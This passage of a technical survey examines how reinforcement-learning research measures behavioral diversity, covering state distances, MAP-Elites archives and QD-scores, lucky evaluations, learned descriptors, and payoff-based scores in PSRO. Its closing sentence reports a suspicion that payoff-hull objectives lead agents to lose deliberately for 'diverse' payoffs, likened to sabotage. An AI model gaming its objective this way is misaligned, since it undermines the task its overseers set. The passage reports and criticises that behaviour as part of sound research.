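Here $d$ is the distance between two states, and $g$ is an increasing function of that distance. The pairing $\rho$ must match the two policies' occupancies, so a frequently visited state appears in many pairs. If $\rho$ is the pairing that minimizes $D$ and $g$ leaves the distance unchanged, $D$ is a Wasserstein distance between occupancies.

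On the grid, each path has seven cells between start and finish. The two zigzag paths share three of these cells and are one diagonal step, or 1.41, apart at each of the other four, for a total distance of 5.7. The total distance between a zigzag path and the edge path is 11.3. State distance therefore ranks the pairs as a human viewer would. But all the paths earn the same reward, so by the swap test both differences are superficial for an agent that is alone on the grid. The example shows that state distance matches visual similarity, but it does not show that state distance finds differences relevant to a task.

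Suppose a football player far from the ball takes random actions while teammates carry out the attack. An action measure counts these choices as diversity, even though they don't change the team's play. A state measure doesn't count actions that leave the player in place, but if the player runs around, the state distance rises too.

Fu and colleagues turn the formula into a training reward in two ways. The first uses a small network trained to estimate a Wasserstein distance. The second compares every state the new policy visits with every state an earlier policy visited and penalizes closeness, using a kernel like the one in Diversity via Determinants (DvD). Scores from the kernel version are harder to interpret, because an exact copy of an earlier policy scores higher if that policy visits widely spread states than if it stays in one place. Both versions use the last four states together,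 so they also capture some information about the order of states.

### Training policies together or one at a time

Policies that are at least a distance $\delta$ apart can be trained jointly or one at a time. Joint training has to satisfy a constraint for every pair, which means 45 constraints for ten policies. Training them one at a time finds the best policy first, then repeatedly adds the best policy that is at least $\delta$ from all those already found. Each stage is simpler, but an early choice can rule out good policies later. Suppose the best policy lies midway between two others that are nearly as good and exactly $\delta$ apart. Joint training can choose the outer two, but training one at a time selects the middle policy first, and the other two are then too close to add.

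Fu and colleagues prove that halving the threshold solves this problem. If policies trained one at a time only have to be $\delta/2$ apart, their total return is at least as high as that of the best jointly trained set with threshold $\delta$.

The proof is by contradiction. If the theorem were false, then for some number $N$ the best $N$ jointly trained policies would all have higher returns than the $N$th policy from one-at-a-time training. One-at-a-time training would have selected one of these policies instead if the distance constraint had allowed it, so each must be less than $\delta/2$ from one of the $N-1$ policies already chosen. Since there are only $N-1$ chosen policies, two of the $N$ must be less than $\delta/2$ from the same one. By the triangle inequality, those two are less than $\delta$ apart, which violates the joint constraint.

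The theorem assumes that each stage finds the best available policy, which reinforcement learning can't guarantee. It also requires a true distance metric. The Wasserstein distance qualifies, but the kernel version and RSPO's cross-entropy do not.

In practice, training policies one at a time worked better than training them jointly on a simple test. An agent earned a reward of 1 for reaching any landmark on a plane, and the experimenters trained as many policies as there were landmarks. The distance between policies depended only on where they ended up. Over six runs, joint training found an average of 2.0 of four landmarks, while one-at-a-time training found 3.5. With five landmarks, the averages were 2.2 and 4.5. Fu and colleagues explain that joint training converged only when the agents explored very little.

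### Distinct strategies in football

Their method, State-based Intrinsic-reward Policy Optimization (SIPO), combines state distance with one-at-a-time training. They compared it with other methods in three football scenarios, training four policies in each of three runs. The score was the number of different routes that the ball took between players:

| Method | Three attackers | Counterattack | Corner kick |
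|---|---|---|---|
| SIPO, Wasserstein version | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| SIPO, kernel version | 3.0 | 3.3 | 2.7 |
| DIPG (compares state occupancies) | 2.7 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| RSPO (compares actions) | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| SMERL (mutual information between skills and states) | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| Ordinary training with four random seeds | 2.7 | 1.7 | 2.0 |

The baseline in the last row, ordinary training repeated with different random seeds and no diversity reward, found more strategies than SMERL in every scenario and more than RSPO in two of the three. Optimizing a diversity score can therefore produce less variety than changing the random seed. DvD matched SIPO with three attackers but ran out of memory in the larger scenarios. TrajeDi failed to converge in the smallest one.

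These methods differ in many ways, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the metric. Fu and colleagues isolated it better in an ablation that replaced the state distance in SIPO's Wasserstein version with the cross-entropy between actions and kept the rest of the method. The number of strategies fell from 3.0 in all three scenarios to 2.7 with three attackers, 2.3 in the counterattack, and 1.7 on corner kicks. The decline was also largest on corner kicks when they added actions to the state description. The smaller differences are uncertain because there were only three runs, with standard deviations of up to 0.8.

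SIPO stood out more with ten policies than with four. With three attackers, its Wasserstein version found 5.7 strategies, compared with 3.7 for DIPG and 2.3 for RSPO. The paper reports no baseline of ten policies that differ only in random seed, so it is unclear how much of this variety would have appeared without a diversity reward.

Training for variety sometimes made policies score less often. The Wasserstein version's policies scored on 56% of corner kicks on average, compared with 71% for ordinary training. The kernel version found slightly fewer strategies but scored on 72%. Different passing routes also aren't necessarily functionally different. Fu and colleagues did not test whether opponents would need to defend differently against each route, and they used the game's built-in players as opponents.

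### State entropy

Fu and colleagues first tried to evaluate the football policies with *state entropy*, which measures how widely a population's visited states are spread. They pooled the states from all four policies and estimated entropy from the distance between each state and its 12th-nearest neighbor. The metric had worked well enough in the combat game StarCraft, where different winning strategies tend to use different parts of the map.

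State entropy failed to identify the more strategically diverse set of policies in one football counterattack comparison. SIPO had found four distinct passing strategies, while four ordinary policies kept passing to the same player, yet the ordinary policies had higher state entropy (0.0397 against 0.0378). An extra pass between nearby players barely changed the spread of states, but shooting from a different position changed it a lot.

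They therefore switched to counting passing routes. The procedure finds the player nearest to the ball at each moment, drops the moments when the ball is between players, and removes repeats, leaving a sequence of players that describes the attack. This better reflects how a team plays, but they chose it after seeing that the first metric disagreed with the recordings. It also counts passes to two interchangeable players as different.

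State entropy can also be misleading when researchers compute it for one policy at a time. *Entropy-Augmented Multi-Objective Policy Optimization in Multiagent Systems* evolves 75 policies for rover teams with two objectives and adds a bonus to each policy's fitness for spreading its rovers' positions over an episode. The bonus increased hypervolume, a measure of how good a range of trade-offs the population offers, by an average of 18% in one experiment and 48% in another, which suggests that wider exploration helped. But the bonus, like average action entropy, doesn't depend on differences between policies, so a population of identical teams could receive the full bonus.

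### Which features count

A state distance depends on which features the state includes and how much weight each receives. Suppose a football state lists the positions of the ball and all the players, and we compare states by Euclidean distance. If two states differ only in the ball's position, by 10 meters, they are 10 apart. If they differ only in the positions of ten uninvolved players, by 5 meters each, they are $\sqrt{10 \times 5^2} = 15.8$ apart, so the irrelevant difference counts for more.

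Fu and colleagues acknowledge that policies may differ only in irrelevant features if the state contains many. They tested SIPO with random noise in its input and still found 3.0 strategies with three attackers. This test is fairly easy because the agents' actions don't affect the noise. Features that agents can change without affecting the task, such as the positions of idle players, are a greater risk because training can make policies differ in these features alone.

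Researchers can leave such features out. Some versions of DIAYN give the classifier only a robot's position on the ground, so the robot learns to move around. Park and colleagues object that someone then has to choose the features, and that the robot may neglect other abilities, such as flipping over. *Diverse Skill Discovery for Quadruped Robots via Unsupervised Learning* (2026) uses a separate classifier for each part of the observation. A difference in one part can then help only one classifier tell skills apart, although a small difference can still be enough for each classifier to reach its maximum. *Focused Skill Discovery* (2025) describes a method that rewards a skill for controlling a chosen feature and penalizes it for affecting the others.

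Other methods change the distance itself. *Group-Invariant Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (2026) lists distances based on the number of steps between states, how controllable a change is, and language. In the language version, which *Guiding Skill Discovery with Foundation Models* (2025) also describes, a foundation model turns each state into a short text, and the distance depends on how much the texts differ in meaning. Two running styles may then count as the same if both are described only as running forward. This is helpful when the style doesn't matter, but it would hide a difference in style that matters when the robot runs on ice.

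## Quality-diversity archives and behavior descriptors

Some methods measure a few chosen features of an episode, together called a *behavior descriptor*, instead of comparing whole states. For a walking robot, the descriptor might be the share of time each foot spends on the ground. Quality-diversity methods use descriptors to build archives of solutions that behave differently from one another and perform well.

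### Novelty search and MAP-Elites

Novelty search, which Lehman and Stanley described in 2011, looks for new behavior and ignores performance. A solution's novelty is the average distance between its descriptor and those of its nearest neighbors, as Flageat and Cully explain in *Uncertain Quality-Diversity* (2023):

$$\text{novelty}(\pi) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\|b(\pi)-b(\pi_j)\|$$

Here $b(\pi)$ is the policy's descriptor and $\pi_1,\dots,\pi_k$ are the $k$ nearest policies. If the descriptor is the robot's final position, a robot that tumbles to a new spot is as novel as one that walks there.

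MAP-Elites, which *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (2015) introduced, looks for the best solution of each kind:

1. Choose the descriptors and divide the space of possible values into cells.
2. Generate some random solutions and put them in their cells.
3. Pick a stored solution at random and change it slightly, for example by adding noise to its network's weights.
4. Run the new solution to measure its descriptor and its performance, or *fitness*.
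5. Store it if its cell is empty or if it has a higher fitness than the solution already there, which it replaces. Then return to step 3.

In *Benchmarking Quality-Diversity Algorithms on Neuroevolution for Reinforcement Learning*, Flageat, Lim and colleagues (2022) divide the contact time of each foot of a two-legged walker into 30 intervals, which gives 900 cells. Hopping on the left foot and hopping on the right foot fall into different cells, so a faster hop on one foot can't replace a slower hop on the other.

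### Coverage and QD-score

*Coverage* is the number or fraction of cells that contain a solution. The *QD-score* is the total fitness of the solutions in all filled cells, so it rises with both breadth and quality. *Behavioral Foundation Models for Quality Diversity* (2026) reports both, along with the fitness of the best solution, as is usual.

The QD-score can favor breadth over quality. An archive with 100 filled cells and a fitness of 0.3 in each scores 30, while one with 40 filled cells and a fitness of 0.7 scores 28. If the task requires a fitness of at least 0.5, the first archive has no usable solutions and the second has 40.

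The ranking also depends on which fitness counts as zero. Subtracting 0.1 from every fitness changes the two scores to 20 and 24, so the second archive now ranks higher. Flageat and colleagues rescale fitness so that the lowest value is 0 and the highest is 1. One very bad solution can then lower the minimum and shift the comparison in favor of archives with more filled cells.

They also recommend plotting an *archive profile*, which shows how many cells contain a solution above each fitness threshold. The area under this curve is proportional to the QD-score, but two archives with the same area can have very different profiles. In the example, the first profile stays at 100 cells up to a fitness of 0.3 and then drops to 0, while the second stays at 40 cells up to 0.7.

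Hedayatian and Nikolaidis (2025) report a case in which breadth outweighed quality in the QD-score. They compared AutoQD, which learns its own descriptors, with a search that used hand-made ones, and scored both on the hand-made grid. On the two-legged Cheetah, AutoQD filled 238 cells and the other search filled 94. AutoQD also had a higher QD-score, about 308,000 to 249,000. But its policies had an average return of 903, compared with 2,526 for the other search, and its best policy was also worse. Many of AutoQD's policies slid along close to the ground with small, rapid leg movements.

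### Descriptors that miss the relevant difference

Suppose the descriptor for a cook is the share of steps taken clockwise around the kitchen. The two onion carriers with different routes then fill separate cells, although they are interchangeable. A stove cook who moves clockwise half the time shares a cell with any carrier who does the same, and MAP-Elites deletes whichever has the lower fitness. A poor descriptor therefore does more harm in an archive than in a metric applied after training, because it makes the search lose solutions as well as miscount them.

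If the descriptor were the number of onions carried, the two carriers would compete for one cell and the stove cook would occupy another. But choosing this descriptor requires knowing in advance that carrying onions distinguishes the roles.

Hedayatian and Nikolaidis's experiments show how much the choice of descriptors can affect a search. On another two-legged walking task, BipedalWalker, the search with hand-made descriptors filled 89 cells with different patterns of foot contact, but none of the policies walked well, and the best had a return of only 7. AutoQD's best policy reached 239 with the same search algorithm and network design.

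Foot contact can still be a good descriptor for another purpose. Flageat and colleagues note that it encourages gaits that help a robot adapt to mechanical damage. If a leg breaks, an archive organized by foot contact may contain a gait that barely uses that leg. The same archive may offer little variety in how the robot holds its body, which could matter if the robot has to carry a load.

### Cell boundaries and grid resolution

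Even with the right descriptor, dividing its range into cells creates errors. Suppose the descriptor runs from 0 to 1 and has ten equal cells. Solutions at 0.299 and 0.301 fill two cells, while solutions at 0.201 and 0.299 compete for one, although they are 49 times as far apart.

Nearly identical behaviors can fill different cells of an archive, and adding descriptors makes this worse because more cells meet at each interior corner of the grid. Four cells meet at a corner when there are two descriptors, but 64 meet when there are six, as in Flageat and colleagues' task for a six-legged robot, so 64 nearly identical gaits could each fill a different cell.

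Hedayatian and Nikolaidis (2025), in *Soft Quality-Diversity Optimization*, propose a score without cells. Each solution contributes value to the region around it, and this value fades with distance. At any point $b$ in the descriptor space, only the largest contribution counts:

$$v(b) = \max_n f_n \exp\left(-\frac{\|b-b_n\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

where $f_n$ is the fitness of solution $n$, $b_n$ is its descriptor, and $\sigma$ controls how quickly its contribution fades. The Soft QD Score adds up this value over the whole space. With $\sigma$ = 0.05, two solutions of equal fitness compare as follows (a single solution scores 1):

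| Descriptors of the two solutions | Filled cells | Soft QD Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.299 and 0.301 | 2 | 1.02 |
| 0.201 and 0.299 | 1 | 1.67 |
| 0.25 and 0.75 | 2 | 2.00 |

The smooth score ranks the pairs correctly, but it requires choosing $\sigma$. As $\sigma$ approaches 0, the score becomes proportional to the ordinary QD-score on a very fine grid, where all non-identical solutions count separately.

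For an ordinary grid, the equivalent choice is the number of cells. Splitting every cell into smaller ones never reduces the number of filled cells and often raises it, even though the solutions stay the same. For example, a thousand policies might fill all 100 cells of a 10 × 10 grid (100% coverage) but 1,000 cells of a 100 × 100 grid (10% coverage). A coverage figure is therefore hard to interpret without the size of the grid.

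Resolution also affects the search, because cells determine which solutions survive. *Differentiable Quality Diversity* (2021) repeated an experiment on a 500 × 500 grid instead of a 100 × 100 one. On the finer grid, CMA-ME, a method that adapts its mutations as it searches, outperformed two versions of MAP-Elites. The coarser grid had limited CMA-ME's performance, partly by making it restart more often.

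Fine grids become impractical with many descriptors. Dividing each of seven descriptors into ten intervals produces 10 million cells. Some archives instead fix the number of cells and assign each solution to the nearest of a set of center points, but in many dimensions each cell covers a very large region. *Quality-Diversity Optimization as Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) uses 512 or 1,024 such cells and reports both coverage and the Vendi Score, which estimates the effective number of different behaviors without using cells. Ten identical solutions have a Vendi Score of 1, and ten completely different ones have a score of 10.

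In an archive without a grid, a cluster of similar solutions that all perform well can have a high QD-score. *Dominated Novelty Search* (2025) avoids this by placing the solutions on a common grid before scoring them.

### Lucky evaluations

MAP-Elites normally evaluates each solution once, which is unreliable if the robot's starting position or sensor readings vary. *Extract-QD Framework* (Flageat, Huber et al., 2025) gives the example of a fast four-legged gait that a faulty sensor records as using only three legs. The gait enters the cell for three-legged walking, and no real three-legged gait is fast enough to replace it. The cell counts toward coverage even though the archive contains no three-legged gait.

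Such errors build up because the search keeps trying variations of stored solutions. Suppose a policy lands in a given cell in one of every 20 episodes. If MAP-Elites evaluates 50 slight variations of it, each with the same chance, the probability that at least one fills the cell is 92%. MAP-Elites never tests the stored solution again, so it stays until another solution in that cell gets a higher score, possibly also by luck.

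To check whether an archive's solutions are in the right cells, researchers run each solution many more times, average its descriptor and fitness, and place it by the usual rules in a new, empty archive, called the *corrected archive*. *Don't Bet on Luck Alone* (2023) calls the original an "illusory archive" if its solutions are in the wrong cells.

The corrections can be large. In one of Flageat, Lim and colleagues' tasks, the four-legged Ant had to reach as many final positions as possible on a 100 × 100 grid. After each solution was re-evaluated 50 times, MAP-Elites lost up to 80% of both its coverage and QD-score. Random search found far fewer solutions but lost a smaller share of them, because it doesn't favor solutions with lucky evaluations.

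Flageat and Cully used 512 re-evaluations on four tasks, with ten runs of each method. On a two-legged walker with a noisy starting pose, ordinary MAP-Elites had a lower corrected QD-score than a version that generated new random policies every time instead of improving stored ones. Lucky solutions would have inflated the uncorrected score for MAP-Elites.

Flageat and Cully also describe a bias toward unpredictable policies, which can fill several cells because they behave differently each time. One policy's randomness then counts as diversity, as it does with population entropy. In a multi-agent task, a policy's behavior also depends on its partners and opponents, so an archive built from one episode per policy may partly record differences between the partners.

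Average descriptors can also mislead. If a robot ends half of its episodes 5 meters to the left and the other half 5 meters to the right, its average final position is in the middle, where it never ends up. A corrected archive would put it in the middle cell. Flageat and Cully also report how much each solution's descriptor varies, which would reveal the problem.

In tests by Flageat and colleagues, evaluating every new solution several times before storing it performed surprisingly badly. This method rejects early policies that walk unreliably but can lead to better ones. Storing promising solutions first and testing them again later worked better. Their Extract-MAP-Elites does this by using a quarter of its evaluations on solutions already in the archive. It removes them, tests them again and puts them back according to their updated averages. Each cell keeps up to eight candidates, so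 it doesn't become empty when one moves. The method did at least as well as the best existing one on each of the standard tasks they tried.

### Descriptors learned from data

Several methods learn the descriptors so that nobody has to choose them. *Unsupervised Behaviour Discovery with Quality-Diversity Optimisation* (2021) describes AURORA, which starts from a robot's raw sensor data. AURORA usually trains an autoencoder, a network that compresses data into a few numbers and then approximately reconstructs the original from them. These numbers become the descriptor.

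AURORA alternates between searching for new solutions and retraining its autoencoder on the solutions it has found. *Relevance-guided Unsupervised Discovery of Abilities with Quality-Diversity Algorithms* (2022) explains that AURORA recomputes every descriptor after retraining, and *Multi-Objective Quality-Diversity in Unstructured and Unbounded Spaces* (2025) adds that AURORA removes all solutions from the archive and reinserts them. A solution can therefore lose its place even if its behavior hasn't changed, and scores from before and after retraining aren't directly comparable.

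*Neuroevolution is a Competitive Alternative to Reinforcement Learning for Skill Discovery* (2022) found that using AURORA's descriptors instead of hand-made ones reduced performance very little. Combined with a stronger search method, they also helped Ant adapt to changes in gravity. So hand-made descriptors aren't always necessary. But an autoencoder keeps the information it needs to reconstruct its data, which may not be the information that matters for the task. In football, for example, ten idle players take more numbers to reconstruct than one ball, so the descriptors may mostly describe the players even when the ball matters more.

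AutoQD represents each policy as a list of 100 numbers computed from how often the policy visits each state and takes each action there. The distance between two lists approximates a statistical distance that is 0 only if the policies visit the same states and take the same actions equally often. AutoQD then finds the directions in which the stored policies vary most, giving more weight to policies with high returns, and uses four of these directions as descriptors.

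This last step makes the descriptors depend on what the search finds early. On Cheetah, sliding was stable and easy to discover, so Hedayatian and Nikolaidis think the descriptors came to represent variations of sliding. On a two-legged walker, AutoQD concentrated on the lowest joints and missed gaits that lift the whole leg. Including actions also brings back the problem of interchangeable thruster commands.

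AutoQD still had the highest QD-score on the hand-made grid in all six tasks. The AutoQD paper also varied the friction in BipedalWalker and measured the return of each population's best policy at every level. The area under the resulting curve was 1,430 for AutoQD, 1,309 for AURORA and 30 for the hand-made descriptors. A version of Diversity via Determinants reached 1,204, although its ten policies filled only about two cells of the hand-made grid, compared with 332 for AutoQD. Much of the ability to cope with new friction therefore didn't depend on having a diverse archive. Diversity may have helped more when the robot's mass changed, where the areas were 296 for AutoQD and 114 for Diversity via Determinants. But AutoQD also had an advantage because its best policy was chosen from hundreds after the change, rather than from ten.

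When descriptors are learned, the data and the compression method determine which behavioral differences count, but people often choose again when they evaluate the result. *Vector Quantized-Elites* (2025), which also learns its descriptors, still measures coverage on a hand-coded grid. The relevance-guided version of AURORA favors descriptors that capture behavior useful for adapting to a task. This seems a more direct way to reduce superficial variation, but someone must specify the task.

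### Archives in competitive games

*Adversarial Coevolutionary Illumination with Generational Adversarial MAP-Elites* (Anne, Syrkis et al., 2025) presents GAME, a method that builds archives for both sides of a game. GAME improves one side against a fixed set of opponents, then uses a varied selection of the results as opponents while it improves the other side. For a battle game and a wrestling game, the descriptor comes from video. The vision model CLIP turns each of ten frames into 256 numbers, for a total of 2,560.

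A grid can't cover so many dimensions, so GAME uses cells whose centers can change. If a new behavior is further from every existing center than the two closest centers are from each other, it replaces one of those two. This prevents near-duplicates from filling neighboring cells, but the distance still depends on appearance, so a tactical difference that is hardly visible in ten frames could go unrecorded.

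GAME found better solutions than a search that improved only one side, but its coverage was lower. Comparing the two by coverage alone would favor the search with weaker solutions.

*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi et al., 2026) uses MAP-Elites to evolve programs for Core War, a game in which small programs share a computer's memory and try to make each other crash. A language model writes and modifies the programs. The grid's descriptors are the number of processes a program starts and how much of the memory it uses. In each round, the search evolves a new champion to beat the previous ones. Replacing the grid with a single cell, so that the search no longer kept different kinds of programs, led to weaker programs.

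They ran this process 96 times from different starting programs and compared the resulting champions. Representations of the champions' code remained as varied as before, but their results against 317 human-written programs became more alike over the rounds, a sign of functional convergence. The trend was weak and appeared only across many runs. Over the same rounds, the champions also improved, beating or tying with more of the human-written programs.

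### Habitats

Bolouri, Mehenni and Toyama (2026), in *Habitats*, describe each agent by its results instead of by features of its behavior. Their system starts without a task. A language model writes reward functions, and the system trains a separate policy on each one. It then scores every policy on every reward function in the population. Reward functions have different scales, so the system rescales the scores on each one so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1. A policy's profile is its list of rescaled scores.

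A policy and its reward function survive only if the policy scores higher on that function than every other policy and also beats an agent that acts at random. A second language model uses the scores to choose what kinds of reward functions to write next.

Bolouri and colleagues measure *behavioral diversity* as the average cosine distance between profiles, which depends on the angle between them. They also count distinct policies, in three steps:

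1. Keep a policy only if its score on its own reward function exceeds the random agent's average by more than half of the random agent's standard deviation.
2. Round every number in its profile to one decimal place.
3. Count policies with the same rounded profile as one.

These rules prevent a new reward function from inflating the count when its policy has learned almost nothing or has the same profile as another policy. If the objectives were to deliver meals and fill pots, the two onion carriers would have the same profile and count once.

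The count can still include superficial differences, because the system also invents the objectives. If one objective rewards walking clockwise and another rewards walking counterclockwise, the policies with those objectives have opposite profiles. Rescaling can also magnify tiny differences. If two policies score 100.1 on their own reward functions and 100.0 on each other's, rescaling in a population of two gives them profiles of (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are as far apart as possible. Both count if they beat the random agent. Cosine distance, by contrast, can miss large differences in skill, since profiles of (0.2, 0.2) and (1, 1) are at distance 0.

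In tests on a card environment and three simulated robots, Habitats ended with an average behavioral diversity of 0.38, compared with 0.22 without the model that plans new reward functions. Habitats acknowledges that each method is measured on its own reward functions, so these figures don't compare behavior on a common scale.

A separate test does use common tasks, ten card tasks chosen before the search began. For each method, a controller learned to switch among 15 of that method's policies. After 10,000 episodes, the controller with Habitats policies beat a policy trained from scratch for 20,000 episodes in 62% of comparisons. Without the planning model, the figure was 53%. This is some evidence that the extra diversity was useful, but the gap is only nine percentage points and there were only three runs.

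Each of the four environments has a single agent, so the profiles show which objectives a policy can achieve alone, but not which partners it would work well with or which opponents would beat it.

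## Payoff-based diversity in competitive games

In a competitive game, researchers can compare policies by their results against different opponents. Two policies that look different but get the same results count as alike, which removes much superficial variation. But a policy can get different results by losing in a new way, and several payoff-based metrics count this as diversity.

### Rock-paper-scissors and exploitability

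A two-player game is *zero-sum* if one player's gain always equals the other's loss. Rock-paper-scissors is an example. If a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, the payoffs to the row player are:

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Paper | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Scissors | −1 | 1 | 0 |

In the *payoff matrix* for a population of trained agents, each row and column represents a policy, and researchers estimate the entries by having the policies play each other many times.

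No single move is best in rock-paper-scissors, because each one loses to another. A player can instead use a *mixture*, picking a policy at random with fixed probabilities before each game. A *Nash equilibrium* is a pair of mixtures in which neither player can gain by changing theirs alone. In the equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors, both players choose each move a third of the time.

*Exploitability* measures how far players are from equilibrium by how much they could gain from switching to a best response. In a symmetric game like this one, the exploitability of a mixture is what a best response earns against it. It is 1 for always playing rock, 0.5 for an equal mixture of rock and paper, and 0 at equilibrium.

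A population's exploitability is that of its best mixture:

$$PE(\Pi) = \min_{\sigma \in \Delta(\Pi)} \max_{\pi} u(\pi, \sigma)$$

Here $\Delta(\Pi)$ is the set of mixtures of policies in the population $\Pi$, and $u(\pi,\sigma)$ is what an opponent's policy $\pi$ earns against the mixture $\sigma$. If the population contains only rock and paper, the best mixture is one-third rock and two-thirds paper. Paper and scissors each earn 1/3 against it, so the population exploitability is 1/3.

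### Policy-Space Response Oracles

Policy-Space Response Oracles (PSRO), which Lanctot and colleagues introduced in 2017, builds a population of policies step by step:

1. Play the existing policies against each other to fill in the payoff matrix.
2. Find a Nash equilibrium of the game in which players can choose only these policies.
3. Train a new policy as a best response to the equilibrium mixture, usually by reinforcement learning.
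4. Add the new policy and repeat until no best response gains anything.

Starting from rock, the process runs as follows:

| Population | Equilibrium among these policies | Its exploitability | Population exploitability | Next policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | Rock | 1 | 1 | Paper |
| Rock, paper | Paper | 1 | 1/3 | Scissors |
| Rock, paper, scissors | One-third each | 0 | 0 | None |

Adding paper to a population that contains only rock is progress, but the exploitability of the equilibrium stays at 1 because paper beats rock, so the equilibrium uses only paper. Population exploitability does reflect the progress.

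In a large game, each best response takes a lot of computation and is only approximate, so training can keep producing policies much like the existing ones. Many researchers therefore add a diversity score to the objective in step 3. The survey *Policy Space Response Oracles* (2024) describes this as one of the main ways to redesign the best response.

### Effective diversity

Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, wanted a diversity score that ignores differences with no effect on outcomes, as well as "agents that lose in new and surprising ways". Their score, *effective diversity*, counts only wins between policies that the equilibrium uses:

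$$d = \sum_{i,j} p_i\, p_j \max(0, A_{ij})$$

where $p_i$ is the equilibrium probability of policy $i$ and $A_{ij}$ is its payoff against policy $j$. In rock-paper-scissors, three pairings are wins for the row player. Each has a probability of 1/9 and a payoff of 1, so effective diversity is 1/3.

Adding a second rock to a population of rock, paper and scissors doesn't change the diversity score. The two rocks share a probability of 1/3, so together they beat scissors and lose to paper as often as the single rock did.

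But effective diversity can fall when a population improves. *Modelling Behavioural Diversity for Learning in Open-Ended Games* (Perez Nieves, Yang and colleagues, 2021) discusses a version of the game with a fourth move that earns 0.4 against each of the others. Once a population includes this move, the equilibrium uses only that move. Population exploitability drops from 0.4 to 0, and effective diversity from 1/3 to 0.

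Balduzzi and colleagues' *rectified* PSRO, a training method based on effective diversity, never finds the fourth move. It trains each equilibrium policy only against opponents that the policy beats or ties. Rock therefore trains against rock and scissors, where playing rock earns 0.5 on average and the fourth move earns only 0.4. The same holds for paper and scissors, so training stops. Ordinary PSRO finds the fourth move because it trains against the equal mixture of rock, paper and scissors, where the fourth move earns 0.4 and the original three earn 0.

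Balduzzi and colleagues found that the rectified method beat ordinary PSRO in their own tests on two games about dividing limited resources. They also warn that the rectified method could produce a large population of narrow specialists, each with a trick that works against only one opponent.

### Expected cardinality

Perez Nieves and colleagues count all policies, including those that the equilibrium doesn't use. Their score starts from the matrix $L = MM^\top$, where $M$ is the payoff matrix. Each entry of $L$ measures how similar two policies' results are. Now imagine drawing a random subset of the population, where the probability of each subset is proportional to the determinant of its part of $L$. Policies with similar results rarely appear together. The diversity score is the average size of the subset, or *expected cardinality*:

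$$EC = \mathrm{Tr}\big(I - (L+I)^{-1}\big)$$

In rock-paper-scissors, the empty subset has weight 1, each single move has weight 2, each pair has weight 3, and all three moves together have weight 0. The weights add up to 16, so the weighted average subset size is (3 × 2 × 1 + 3 × 3 × 2)/16 = 1.5. The full set has weight 0 because the three payoff rows add up to zero, so each row can be computed from the other two. The determinant alone would therefore give rock-paper-scissors a diversity of 0, even though no two moves are the same.

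Expected cardinality depends on the units of the payoffs. If a win is worth 10 instead of 1, the score rises from 1.5 to 1.99, although the game is strategically the same.

Perez Nieves and colleagues added this score to PSRO's training objective and tested the resulting method on a payoff matrix of 888 policies for the video game StarCraft. They report that it had the lowest exploitability of all methods compared, using fewer than 50 of the policies. They attribute this to avoiding cycles in which ordinary PSRO rediscovers strategies it already has.

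### The payoff hull

Another approach treats each policy's row of payoffs as a point in space, with mixtures of policies as the points in between. The set of all these points is the *payoff hull*, which Balduzzi and colleagues call the gamescape. For rock-paper-scissors, the hull is a triangle, and adding a second rock policy doesn't enlarge it.

Liu, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Unifying Behavioral and Response Diversity for Open-ended Learning in Zero-sum Games*, score a new policy by the squared distance between its payoff row $m$ and the nearest point of the hull:

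$$D_{\text{payoff}} = \min_{\beta \ge 0,\ \sum_i\beta_i = 1} \|M^\top \beta - m\|^2$$

They add a second score for behavior, based on *state-action occupancy*, which is how often a game reaches each state with each combination of actions. The score is the divergence between the occupancy when the new policy plays and when the current equilibrium mixture plays. They argue that a metric needs both scores because a small difference in behavior can make a huge difference in reward.

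The behavior score compares the new policy only with the equilibrium mixture, so it can reward duplicates of existing policies. In rock-paper-scissors, a second policy that always plays rock gets a positive score because the equilibrium mixture plays rock only a third of the time.

### A policy that loses in a new way

Suppose rock-paper-scissors has an extra move, the blunder, which earns −1 against rock, −3 against paper and −1 against scissors. Rock *dominates* it, meaning rock does better against each of these opponents. No player should use the blunder, and adding it to a population can't lower the population's exploitability.

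Each row of the table adds one policy to rock, paper and scissors: the blunder, a second rock, or the fourth move that beats everything by 0.4. Expected cardinality and distance use payoffs against the three original moves.

| Added policy | Effective diversity | Expected cardinality | Distance from payoff hull | Population exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.33 | 1.50 | – | – |
| Second rock | 0.33 | 1.58 | 0 | Stays at 0 |
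| Blunder | 0.33 | 2.35 | 2.97 | Stays at 0 |
| Move that beats everything | 0 | 1.82 | 0.69 | Falls from 0.4 to 0 |

Effective diversity correctly ignores the blunder but penalizes the best move. Expected cardinality and the payoff hull both count the blunder as adding more diversity than the best move. The behavior score in Liu and colleagues' method doesn't correct this, because the blunder is also a new action.

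The blunder would pass part of the swap test, because replacing rock with it changes the outcomes, but the opponent's best response is still paper. A policy that changes outcomes is therefore not necessarily worth having in a competitive population.

Such a score can also mislead training. Suppose the learner has only rock and paper, while the opponent has all three moves. The opponent's equilibrium mixture is two-thirds paper and one-third scissors. Scissors earns 0.67 against this mixture, and adding it would reduce the learner's exploitability from 1/3 to 0. The blunder earns −2.33 and would not reduce exploitability. But the squared distance from the payoff hull is 4.5 for scissors and 8.83 for the blunder, so the training objective is higher for the blunder when the diversity weight is above about 0.7.

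Liu and colleagues noticed that their payoff term can push a policy that starts out badly toward even lower rewards. They therefore train first on reward and behavior, then add the payoff term.

The results show that the choice of diversity score sometimes matters little. In a test game where strategies are points on a plane with seven hills, the combined method ended with an exploitability of 0.133, while a version of PSRO that trains several best responses in parallel, with no diversity term, reached 0.132. The combined method had a slightly better population worst-case payoff (−0.122 against −0.125). It did better in simulated football, where it had the largest average goal difference against the built-in players and won about 60% of its matches against other training methods.

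### Why a larger payoff hull is not enough

Yao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Policy Space Diversity for Non-Transitive Games*, prove that enlarging the payoff hull is neither necessary nor sufficient for reducing population exploitability. They also suspect that it encourages agents to lose deliberately to get "diverse" payoffs, a competitive counterpart to sabotage in cooperative games.

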